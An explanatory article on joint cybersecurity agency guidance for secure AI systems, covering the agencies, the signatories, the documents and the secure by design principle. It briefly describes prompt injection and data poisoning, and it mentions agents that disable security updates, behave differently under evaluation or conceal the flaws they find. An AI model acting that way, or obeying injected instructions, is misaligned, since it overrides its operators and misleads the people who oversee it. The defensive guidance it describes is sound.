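# Joint national cybersecurity agency guidelines for secure AI development and deployment

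## Joint cybersecurity guidance and the main documents on AI

Joint cybersecurity guidance is advice that government agencies from several countries publish together on protecting computer systems. Since November 2023, such agencies have issued a series of these documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the first, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Later documents cover running AI systems built by another company, the data that AI systems learn from, AI in industrial plants, and AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model plans and takes actions through other software with little human intervention. The advice is voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company or public body to follow it.

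### The agencies

A national cybersecurity agency helps a country's government, companies and citizens protect their computers and networks. It warns of newly found software flaws, publishes advice and helps organisations after a break-in. Several of these agencies are part of signals intelligence services, which intercept communications and whose staff know from their own work how intruders get in.

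The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and advises government, business and the public. CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, defends the federal government's civilian networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals. The National Security Agency (NSA) describes itself as a combat support agency of the Department of War and a member of the US intelligence community. It collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the networks that carry military and intelligence secrets. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does the same two jobs for Australia and publishes its advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, whose agencies have signed most of the joint documents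 on AI.

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center led two of those documents. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's outgoing director, announced the centre in September 2023, as US defence and intelligence systems were taking in more AI, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Its task is to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among the companies that supply the US military. The centre has since changed its name, and its web page is now titled *Super Intelligence Security Center* (NSA). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the US federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. The official term includes ordinary AI, although researchers normally use it only for machines that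 would far surpass people.

### Guidance, standards, directives and laws

One agency usually drafts a joint document. Partner agencies then comment on the draft, and those that agree add their names and seals, a step the agencies call co-sealing. ASD's guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), is one example. According to its summary of changes, ASD revised and expanded its own earlier version with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The new version adds sections on quarantining and testing outside data before use, and on checking that a model performs as expected.

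An agency's seal puts its reputation behind the advice but doesn't oblige readers to follow it. In the UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the agencies provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for damage from its use, except where the law requires it. They also say that not every guideline will apply directly to every organisation.

Technical standards are more exacting. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization adopts them through a formal procedure, and their requirements are meant to be precise enough for an auditor to check a product or company against them. Standards, too, are voluntary until a contract or law requires them. A directive is an order. CISA can issue binding operational directives to US federal civilian agencies, but not to private companies. A law binds everyone within its scope and usually carries penalties.

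The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same ground as the joint documents. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing on joint guidance about listing the components of AI systems, contrasts the voluntary guidance with parallel obligations under the AI Act, which will bind companies once they take effect. The briefing adds that following the guidance could help a company meet at least some of those obligations.

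Several of the documents also carry the marking TLP:CLEAR, which is not a security classification but a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Security teams use the protocol to tell recipients how far they may share information. TLP:RED restricts it to the individual recipients, TLP:AMBER and TLP:GREEN allow wider sharing, and TLP:CLEAR lets anyone share it, subject to copyright. According to the cover note on CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a source may use TLP:CLEAR when it foresees little or no risk of misuse. The marking does not indicate whether anyone must follow the advice.

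### Machine learning and how attackers exploit it

The NCSC and CISA use "AI" to mean machine learning. At the launch of the 2023 guidelines, CISA stated that they apply to all types of AI system, not just the most advanced, or "frontier", models. A machine-learning model is software that finds patterns in data without a programmer specifying the rules. For example, engineers give a spam filter a large number of emails that people have already sorted into junk and genuine, and the software identifies which features are typical of junk.

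The filter stores what it has learned as numbers called model weights. In a toy filter, the word "lottery" might have a weight of +3 and the name of the recipient's employer a weight of −2, and any email with a total above 2 goes to the junk folder. A large language model, which generates text in reply to text, has billions of weights or more, and their individual meanings are far harder to interpret. In both cases the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it.

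Many organisations that offer AI to their customers never have a copy of the model's weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For instance, when a traveller types a question into an airline's chatbot, the airline's website may send it through an API to an AI company's computers and show the answer that comes back. The 2023 guidelines are for these organisations as well as those that use hosted models.

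Adversarial machine learning means exploiting weaknesses, other than ordinary software flaws, in the machine-learning parts of a system. The UK NCSC and its partners say its effects include worse classification or prediction, unauthorized actions by users, and leaks of sensitive information about the model. In the toy filter, a plain lottery email scores 3 and goes to junk. If the spammer adds a line that mentions the recipient's employer, the score falls to 3 − 2 = 1 and the email reaches the inbox. The spammer hasn't broken into the system, and the filter has no bug in the usual sense because it added up its weights correctly.

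In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the training data or user feedback that the model learns from. Suppose the spammer opens thousands of accounts, sends lottery emails to them and clicks "not junk" on each one. When the engineers next retrain the filter on this feedback, the weight of "lottery" might drop from 3 to 1, and lottery emails would then get through to everybody without being disguised.

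Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the operator meant the model to treat as data. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that monitors a mailbox, reads a phishing email containing a malicious prompt, and downloads malware. This works because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the email as text, and has no reliable way to tell which to obey. The attacker does not have to write to the victim, because an agent can also pick up instructions from a web page when it runs a search. The agencies call this indirect prompt injection.

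### Protecting AI and two neighbouring subjects

CISA and its partners define security by properties of information and information systems such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read restricted information, integrity means that nobody tampers with the content, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality, and poisoning attacks damage integrity. A "sponge" attack, as ASD's ACSC describes it, reduces availability by sending inputs that make an AI system use up its computing power, memory or API calls until it can no longer serve anyone else.

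Protecting AI systems from such attacks is easy to confuse with two other tasks: defending against attackers who use AI, and preventing harm from AI that works as built. For example, if a thief tricks a bank's chatbot into disclosing another customer's balance, the bank has failed to protect its AI system, and the joint documents discussed here are meant to prevent that. If the thief uses some other chatbot to write persuasive emails to the bank's customers, AI is the attacker's tool and the bank's own system is not involved. If the bank's chatbot talks a customer into a ruinous loan because of how it was trained, the harm occurs without any attacker.

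The agencies publish separate documents on attackers who use AI. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a call to action on the risks of frontier AI, which NCSC NZ published as *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits for carrying out attacks with AI agents. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that, in CISA's view, these tools don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, but let them hit more organisations, and faster. Defenders can also use AI, and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies explain how in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*.

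Harm from AI that works as built is mainly a matter for AI safety researchers and regulators, but the line between safety and security has become harder to draw. The 2026 guidance on agents covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks by outsiders. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. This concerns cybersecurity agencies because it makes the system easier to attack, even though no attacker caused it. The agencies also discuss agents that behave differently under evaluation or conceal the flaws they discover. The guidance on industrial plants uses "safety" in an older, narrower sense, meaning that machinery, a dam or a water treatment works does not injure people or damage property.

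### The documents

The agencies wrote these documents for different readers. The 2023 guidelines are mainly for providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. In January 2024 ASD led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which CISA (2024) announced as joint guidance on using AI systems securely. ASD's ACSC intends it both for organisations that maintain their own AI systems and for those that use somebody else's. The NSA's centre then wrote guidance for deployers, organisations that run or use AI built by another organisation. In its announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA also encouraged readers to review the two earlier documents, which the new guidance supplements.

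The NSA's centre also led the May 2025 guidance on data security. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* recommends it in particular to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The December 2025 principles on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, are also meant for critical infrastructure operators. The guidance on agents followed on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026) justified it by the new risks from agents' autonomy and their many connections to other systems.

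France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) for the AI summit in Paris and lists partners from across Europe and from South Korea as co-signatories. The supply chain guidance of March 2026 covers everything that an organisation may obtain from others to build an AI system. NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) breaks this down into data, models, software, hardware and services. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. The Italian and German cybersecurity agencies negotiated minimum contents for such a list for AI within the G7, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

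| Date | Document | Lead | Main audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC (UK) and CISA (US) | Providers of AI systems | Build security into every stage of an AI system's life |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD (Australia) | Organisations that use AI, their own or a third party's | Explain the main threats and how to reduce them |
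| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA's AI centre (US) | Organisations that run AI which others built | Protect AI systems in operation, and detect and respond to attacks |
| February 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | ANSSI (France) | Organisations that adopt AI | Analyse the cyber risks of AI and of its supply chain |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA's AI centre (US) | Defence contractors, federal agencies, critical infrastructure | Protect the data that trains and feeds AI |
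| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA (US) and ASD (Australia) | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Bring AI into industrial control systems without endangering safety or service |
| March 2026 | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* | ASD (Australia) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Reduce the risks of components from outside |
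| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | ASD (Australia) | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Limit what AI agents can reach and do |
| May 2026 | *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* | G7 working group; Italy and Germany negotiated the text | Public and private organisations | Show what an AI system consists of |

ASD led or co-led four of the nine documents, more than any other agency. The documents' dates can differ by a day between countries. For example, the principles on operational technology are dated 3 December 2025, but ASD's ACSC lists them under 4 December.

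The table excludes a newer American document because only US agencies took part. In October 2026, the NSA's renamed centre joined CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in publishing practices for preparing for and managing incidents that involve AI. NSA (2026) announced them under the heading of "super intelligence".

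## Who wrote and endorsed the 2023 guidelines

In a June 2023 speech at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's NCSC, urged companies to build security into AI systems as they develop them. She warned of the dangers of adding it years later. The NCSC published the guidelines that November. In its press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agency described them as an international effort to address the problem Cameron had raised.

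### How the guidelines came about

Several governments were working on AI policy at the time. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, which included protecting their model weights. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on safe and secure AI. On 1 and 2 November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participating countries agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. The G7 was also drawing up a code of conduct for developers of such models as part of its Hiroshima AI Process.

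In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post, Claire W wrote that the guidelines build on the American commitments and complement the executive order and the G7's code, but focus more closely on cybersecurity. The summit had stressed a secure by design approach, which Claire W called the key principle behind the guidelines. Claire W also promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the text regularly, and invited feedback on how organisations had put it into practice.

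CISA announced the guidelines on Sunday, 26 November 2023. The NCSC published them the next day and held a launch event that afternoon for 100 guests from industry, government and partner agencies.

The NCSC's press release calls the guidelines "UK-developed" but also credits CISA, industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries with contributing. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency says the UK NCSC led the work and the others endorsed it. The guidelines' disclaimer, however, presents all the signatories as authors. None of these descriptions shows which partner wrote or changed a particular passage.

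### What an endorsement includes

An agency that adds its seal endorses the advice as sound, but does not promise to follow it in its own systems, translate or promote it, or check whether domestic companies follow it. The seal also does not commit the rest of the agency's government.

No signatory had undertaken to make developers invest in protecting their customers, but some officials made the signatures sound like a stronger commitment. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called the guidelines "an historic agreement" that developers must make this investment. Brodie, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, advised that AI providers would be liable for breaching the guidelines only if their contracts with customers required them to comply.

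In the disclaimer, the agencies decline liability for damage and state that they do not endorse or recommend any outside organisation, product or service. A company that helped with the guidelines therefore can't present the agencies' seals as official approval of its own AI system.

### The signatories

The UK NCSC document carries the names of 23 bodies from 18 countries.

| Country | Signatories |
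|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Chile | Government CSIRT (computer security incident response team) |
| Czechia | National Cyber and Information Security Agency |
| Estonia | Information System Authority; National Cyber Security Centre |
| France | ANSSI |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) |
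| Israel | National Cyber Directorate |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Japan | National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC); Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Nigeria | National Information Technology Development Agency |
| Norway | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs; NASK National Research Institute |
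| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre |
| United States | CISA; NSA; FBI |

Agencies from every G7 and Five Eyes country signed the guidelines, as did agencies from countries outside both groups, such as Chile, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Singapore. Some signatories are not cybersecurity agencies. For example, the FBI is a police and domestic intelligence service, and Nigeria's signatory promotes information technology in general.

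Published counts of the signatories vary. Some reports give 21, which leaves out the two lead agencies, and the NCSC's press release lists 22 because it omits the Polish ministry.

China and India did not sign, although both had joined the Bletchley Declaration less than four weeks earlier. The NCSC's announcement lists the countries that signed but not those invited, so it is unclear whether China, for instance, declined or was never invited. Six of the European Union's 27 member states signed, but no EU body did. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure called the EU "a notable absentee" in Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security*, without suggesting a reason. The guidelines' reading list does include an AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

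### The contributors

The agencies thank 17 organisations for contributing to the guidelines. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research organisations:

- the Alan Turing Institute
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- RAND
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University
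- the Stanford Center for AI Safety
- the Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance.

The contributors come from far fewer countries than the signatories. Google DeepMind and the Alan Turing Institute are based in Britain, and the other 15 contributors are American.

Only government bodies endorsed and co-sealed the document, although Computer Weekly reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had done so. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* distinguished contributors from endorsers, but it too counted Amazon among the contributors.

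Amazon is not one of the 17, but AI Business' *Build More Secure AI* named it as having assisted, along with Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online library of AI models. Brodie counted 19 contributors, including Amazon, which matches the 17 plus these two. Both names were missing from the copy of the UK NCSC document that the American Hospital Association posted on 29 November. The likeliest explanation is that the agencies removed them within days of release, but the later version doesn't mention or explain a change.

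The Australian Cyber Security Centre's web version (2023), dated 27 November, lists only 16 names in its acknowledgements because Inflection is missing as well. It gives no reason for the omission either. The acknowledgements therefore don't reliably show which companies took part.

Amazon and Meta are not among the 17 contributors, though both were among the seven companies that first made the White House commitments in July 2023. The other five, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI, all contributed to the guidelines. Apple, Nvidia and all Chinese companies are also absent.

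### What the agencies did after signing

Some signatories helped distribute the guidelines. The Australian agency republished the full text as a web page and issued translations in June 2024, including NCSC's *Linee guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale sicuri* (2024) in Italian and a Korean version. Another, NCSC's *Ol guideline bilong secure AI system development* (2024), is in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, which had not signed the guidelines. Japan's NISC announced its signature on 28 November 2023 and supplied a provisional Japanese translation, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software information. New Zealand's agency posted the UK NCSC document on its website and later added links to further joint guidance on AI.

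In its press release, the NSA presented the guidelines to its own readers as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet" and recommended them for systems that include those of the US military, its suppliers and national security agencies (NSA, 2023). The NSA also led the work on the 2024 deployment guidance, which builds on the 2023 guidelines.

It is unclear whether other signatories, such as the agencies of Chile and Nigeria, did anything with the guidelines beyond signing them. Signing did not commit them to do anything more.

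### Later coalitions

The 2024 deployment guidance has far fewer authors, all from the Five Eyes countries. The NSA said it intended the document for national security purposes, although it could help anyone bringing AI into a managed environment, especially where the threat and the value at stake are high. The national security purpose may explain why the NSA worked with its closest intelligence partners.

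Canada did not sign the 2025 data guidance, although the other four Five Eyes countries did, and it is not clear why. Canada had signed in 2023 and 2024, and its agency was again a partner on Australia's supply chain guidance in March 2026 and the guidance on agents that May. Its absence in 2025 therefore doesn't seem to have been a lasting withdrawal.

However, the French-led risk analysis of February 2025 and Australia's supply chain guidance both had signatories from outside the Five Eyes. Every country that has led a joint AI document since 2023 signed the 2023 guidelines, but the partners have varied between documents, and not every 2023 signatory has joined all the later ones.

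### Whether breadth helps or dilutes

A long list of signatories can make advice more persuasive. Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK’s NCSC Publishes “The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* called the number of contributors and endorsers one of the most impressive things about the guidelines, and argued that it makes sense to listen when so many organisations agree on good practice. Broad endorsement also lets a company that sells the same AI product in Germany, Japan and the United States work from one set of recommendations. Wide agreement may matter to regulators too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* suggested that American regulators might use the text to decide what counts as "reasonable" security for AI.

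However, a text that 23 bodies can accept may require little. CyberScoop's *US and UK release guidelines for secure AI development* found the guidelines thin on technical detail. SiliconANGLE (2023) called them a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that restate long-held security precepts, but said they also flesh out current practice for AI. The wording partly supports these criticisms. The agencies ask for "appropriate access controls" to models and data and "appropriate restrictions" on what an AI component may do, but leave the reader to work out what is appropriate.

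The guidelines may be vague because of their scope as well as the size of the coalition. They cover every type of machine learning, from design to maintenance, in about 20 pages. A spam filter and a large language model need different protection, so even a single agency would have had to write in general terms. For more detail, the agencies refer readers to other publications, several of them by signatories, including three from Germany's BSI.

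Some requests are also specific and could cost providers money. The agencies want providers to give customers high-quality audit logs, the records that investigators need after a break-in, at no extra charge. They also want providers to publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each model file as soon as training ends, so that users can check that nobody has altered it. These requests are in the final text even though 11 technology companies contributed to it, so the companies and the many signatories did not make everything vague. It is impossible to judge whether they weakened other passages without seeing the earlier drafts. Comparing the guidelines with the 2024 deployment guidance doesn't settle the question, because that document has both fewer signatories and a narrower subject, and either could explain its greater technical detail.

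## The secure by design principle

Secure by design means that technology makers take responsibility for their customers' security, starting before they build a product. The principle underlies the 2023 guidelines, but the agencies first set it out in advice on software in general, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published on 13 April 2023. Ten agencies from seven countries signed that document, then a record for a CISA publication.

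That October the agencies issued a revised version of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, with 18 signatories. Wheeler (2023) noted in *Secure by Design* that it had grown from 14 pages to 36, mainly because readers had asked for more detail. The revision also states that the principles apply to makers of AI systems and models.

### Design, default and repair after release

The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker built it to protect "reasonably" against attackers who try to gain access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. They expect such products to still have flaws, but argue that a large share of flaws come from a few root causes, which makers can remove.

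The agencies want software makers to remove whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection, because security "bolted on" after release leaves customers installing one fix after another at their own expense. If a web shop's software pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. If the maker corrects only the reported form, attackers can look for another with the same flaw. When developers use parameterised queries throughout, the database receives the command and the visitor's text separately, so the text can't become part of the command.

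A product is secure by default if, as delivered, it protects against the most common threats without the customer having to change settings or pay extra. A router with carefully written code is still insecure by default if every unit has the password "admin". The April version defined secure by design and secure by default separately, while the October version treats secure by default as a form of secure by design.

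Many makers supply a hardening guide, a list of settings that customers should change to make the product safer. The agencies want makers to ship products with safe settings by default and replace the hardening guide with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

### The three principles

The agencies first ask makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and judge their work by what happens to customers rather than by how much they spend on security. Makers should provide security logs at no extra charge and stop shipping products with shared default passwords. After a break-in, some makers say that the customer had not turned on a protective feature. The agencies want these makers to consider turning the feature on for everyone, free of charge.

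Under "radical transparency and accountability", makers should record their products' flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry should be complete and correct, and include the flaw's root cause. They should also let outside researchers test their products without fear of legal action. The agencies warn against treating a high number of CVE entries as a sign of failure, since thorough testing finds more flaws.

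A common objection is that openness gives attackers a roadmap. The agencies reply that attackers do well enough without one, but they cite no studies, and elsewhere in the document they warn that hardening guides can be a roadmap for adversaries. The two statements are compatible if the danger depends on whether the weakness still exists. Attackers can do little with an account of how a maker eliminated a flaw, but they can make good use of a list of unsafe settings that many customers have never changed.

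The last principle concerns leadership. The agencies want each maker to name a senior executive who can delay a release or drop a popular feature to make a product safer, because engineers usually can't. They also suggest linking pay and promotion to customers' security. In support, they quote the quality expert J. M. Juran, who knew of no company that had become a leader in quality without its top managers guiding the effort. His observation is weak evidence that leadership is enough, because it leaves out companies whose managers led such an effort and failed.

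### The argument for moving the burden to makers

Secure by design means that makers should carry more of the burden of security. The argument for it is that customers can't see or repair the flaws in what they buy, and that makers can do so at a lower total cost but aren't rewarded for it by the market.

The claim about customers is strongest for flaws in the code, because most buyers can't inspect or rewrite it. Small organisations also lack the money, time and expertise to follow hardening guides, some of which are hard to find or assume long experience. The UK NCSC and its partners similarly say in the 2023 guidelines that users typically can't fully evaluate the risks of an AI system. They also count companies that build somebody else's AI component into their own product as users.

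Customers can still postpone updates, keep outdated network protocols running or leave an administrator's account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The agencies acknowledge that many customers don't keep up, but say makers can design for this by requiring multi-factor authentication unless the administrator opts out and by repeating warnings like a seat-belt chime. These measures help when customers are careless or busy. If a business knowingly accepts a risk, the agencies leave the choice to its senior executives.

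The agencies support their claim about cost by arguing that security work by a relatively small number of makers benefits all their customers, but they give no figures. Suppose removing a flaw before release takes a maker 100 hours, and installing a later fix takes each of 5,000 customers two hours. Prevention then saves 9,900 hours, before counting any break-ins. With only ten customers, installing the fix would take 20 hours in all, and prevention would be worth the 100 hours only if the flaw was likely to cause serious damage. The argument is therefore strongest for widely used products and for those, such as hospital systems, where a break-in can injure people.

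The agencies concede that secure by design may raise development costs and that smaller makers may struggle with many of the suggestions. They also want makers to put security before new features and speed to market, which may delay releases. But they argue that the practices take less effort once they are routine, and that makers spend less on maintenance and fixes in the long term. This is plausible, but the document has no data on how long a maker must wait for the savings. It allows makers to start with new or critical products and improve old code gradually.

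In the example above, a maker that skips the work saves 100 hours and leaves its customers with 10,000 hours of work. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design initiative, argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026) that the software industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety. Makers can also earn more by leaving protection out of the basic product. Some charge extra to connect their product to a single sign-on service, which lets staff use one well-protected account for many programs. Customers will pay for a security feature on a price list, but they can't easily tell whether one product has fewer hidden flaws than another.

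The agencies also tell makers that security will improve their reputation and lower their costs. If those benefits were large and quick, makers would already have a good reason to act, and a campaign would be less necessary. The agencies' claim is consistent with the need for a campaign only if the benefits come too late, or are too hard to see, to influence most business decisions.

Voluntary advice probably cannot move the burden if the market does not reward security. The document creates no liability and, according to its disclaimer, does not automatically serve as a regulatory document. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the effort as a step towards the Biden administration's aim of making software makers liable for flaws in their products. The document's premises support a liability law at least as well as they support voluntary advice.

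Without liability for makers, the agencies rely on customers to ask hard questions and include security in their purchasing criteria, an approach they call "secure by demand". But this returns some of the work to customers who, according to the argument for secure by design, can't judge what they buy. The approach may work better for governments and large companies, which can employ experts and whose demands could improve products that small firms also use.

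The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, supported the agencies' goals in its response to CISA, but preferred flexible principles to rigid controls and suggested testing for vulnerabilities as part of procurement (SIIA (2024)). Flexible principles suit an industry that makes everything from games to hospital software, but they make it harder to show that a particular company has failed to comply.

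AI has made the argument more urgent. Zabierek and Lord write that AI tools are now finding flaws that have sat in widely used software for years. They don't object to telling customers to install fixes faster, but they think it can't keep pace. AI can also help makers. CIS's *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice* presents an updated guide, written with the industry group SAFECode, that covers using AI to find vulnerabilities and help repair them. Cheaper repair weakens the makers' objection about cost, but customers still have to install fixes for products they already own.

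### What the principle means for a learned model

CISA first argued that AI needs no separate principle. In the August 2023 CISA blog post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and must be secure by design like any other software. Much of their advice concerns the ordinary code around a model. For example, a program that opens a model file should not run malicious code hidden in it. They also recommend CVE entries for flaws in AI systems, and call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, the later work that developers create by taking shortcuts now.

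Lai and Spring concede that some problems remain after makers have done all this. For example, an attacker can craft an input that makes a self-driving car misread the road, which both accept is different in practice from attacks on ordinary software. But they think such problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the computer it runs on.

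That order of priorities makes sense for a company whose AI runs on a poorly protected server, but it is less convincing when anyone can send input to the model. Securing the server would not stop the spammer who adds the name of the recipient's employer to an email, because that trick requires no access to the server.

Removing the root cause is also harder in a learned model, because engineers write the training procedure and not the resulting behaviour. In the toy spam filter, they could stop the spammer by changing the weight of the employer's name from −2 to 0. A lottery email that mentions the employer would then score 3 instead of 1 and go to junk, but so would a colleague's genuine email about the office lottery. A large language model has no single weight that engineers could change to stop an attack such as prompt injection. They can train it further on examples of the attack, but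 success in their tests does not prove that no other wording of the attack will work.

In the revised *Shifting the Balance*, CISA and its partners allow for this difference. They say that some practices may need modification for AI but that the three principles apply to all AI systems. This is reasonable because the principles describe a company's duties, not a programming technique. A provider that can't make a model's behaviour fully reliable can still limit what the model can access. If a bank's chatbot can open only the account of the customer who is logged in, no message will make it reveal another customer's balance. The provider can also leave risky functions off until a customer chooses to use them, and explain which risks remain. Secure by design then means limiting the damage from a successful attack, because the maker can't remove the whole class of flaw as it can with parameterised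 queries.

Transparency is also more difficult with AI. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws lessons for AI from the security community's experience with openness, but also identifies ways modern AI differs from other security-critical systems. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so Lai and Spring suggest that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to its training data. A developer that published a model's weights for outside inspection might expose private information. Disclosing a flaw is also riskier when no reliable fix exists, but customers still need to know about it so they can limit their use of the model.

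Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, argued that AI is too powerful and moves too fast for the usual practice of selling flawed products and expecting consumers to fix them, according to Digital Watch's *US official warns of rising AI cyber-threats*. Her argument is a good reason to do more work before release, but it doesn't show that makers know how to build a model that attackers can't mislead.

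### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

On 8 May 2024 CISA launched a voluntary pledge for companies that make business software. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- increase the use of multi-factor authentication
- reduce default passwords
- reduce one or more classes of vulnerability
- get customers to install more security fixes
- publish a policy that lets the public test products and report flaws
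- publish accurate and timely CVE entries
- help customers gather evidence of break-ins.

Signers of the pledge promise to work towards measurable progress on its seven goals within a year. None of the goals is specific to AI, so a company could make progress on all of them without making its models harder to mislead.

According to CISA, the pledge began with 68 companies. Federal News Network reported 140 about a month later, and CISA later counted more than 250. The highest figure, 367, appears in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* by the security company Bright Defense, which took it from CISA's list of signers.

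The number of signers is weak evidence of how much safer their products have become. According to CISA, companies decide how to meet and demonstrate each goal, and they may begin with only some of their products. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects accounts that some companies have published of their progress, but CISA does not endorse those companies or their products. Because each company chooses its own measures, nobody can add up the results or reliably compare signers. Even with a common measure, signers would need to be compared with companies that didn't sign, since companies that already took security seriously may have been the most willing to join.

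ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the pledge's goals are not legally binding and that CISA has little recourse if signers pick and choose among them. Unmitigated Risk's *Proactive Security* also criticised the pledge for having no timeline, although the goals do refer to a period of one year. Companies promise only to make progress within that year, and CISA can't penalise those that make none.

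In 2026 the pledge's future at CISA is uncertain. Zabierek and Lord have left the agency, which has lost many staff, and on 9 November they launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit that plans to measure the state of software security and change the incentives behind it. DiMolfetta described this as an attempt to develop their earlier work (*CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026). CISA continues to promote at least one of the pledge's aims. In July 2026 it and the NSA, with partners from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, issued guidance on programmes for reporting vulnerabilities (Jamison, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026).

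## What the 2023 guidelines ask across the life cycle of an AI system

The UK NCSC and its partners apply secure by design to AI by treating security as a requirement throughout a system's life cycle, from the first design to retirement. Their 2023 document contains 17 guidelines: four on design, four on development, five on deployment, and four on operation and maintenance.

Securing only one stage isn't enough. According to NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a more detailed companion to the guidelines, flaws introduced during development spread through the rest of the system's life. A model can also become less reliable after release, even if nobody changes it, because customers send it new kinds of data and attackers find new attack methods.

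Suppose a motor insurer builds a claims assistant. A customer describes an accident and uploads a garage's repair estimate as a PDF. The insurer's software sends both through an API to a language model running on an AI company's computers. The model summarises the claim and recommends whether to pay it. The agencies count the insurer as a provider because it offers the assistant under its own name, even though it has no copy of the model's weights.

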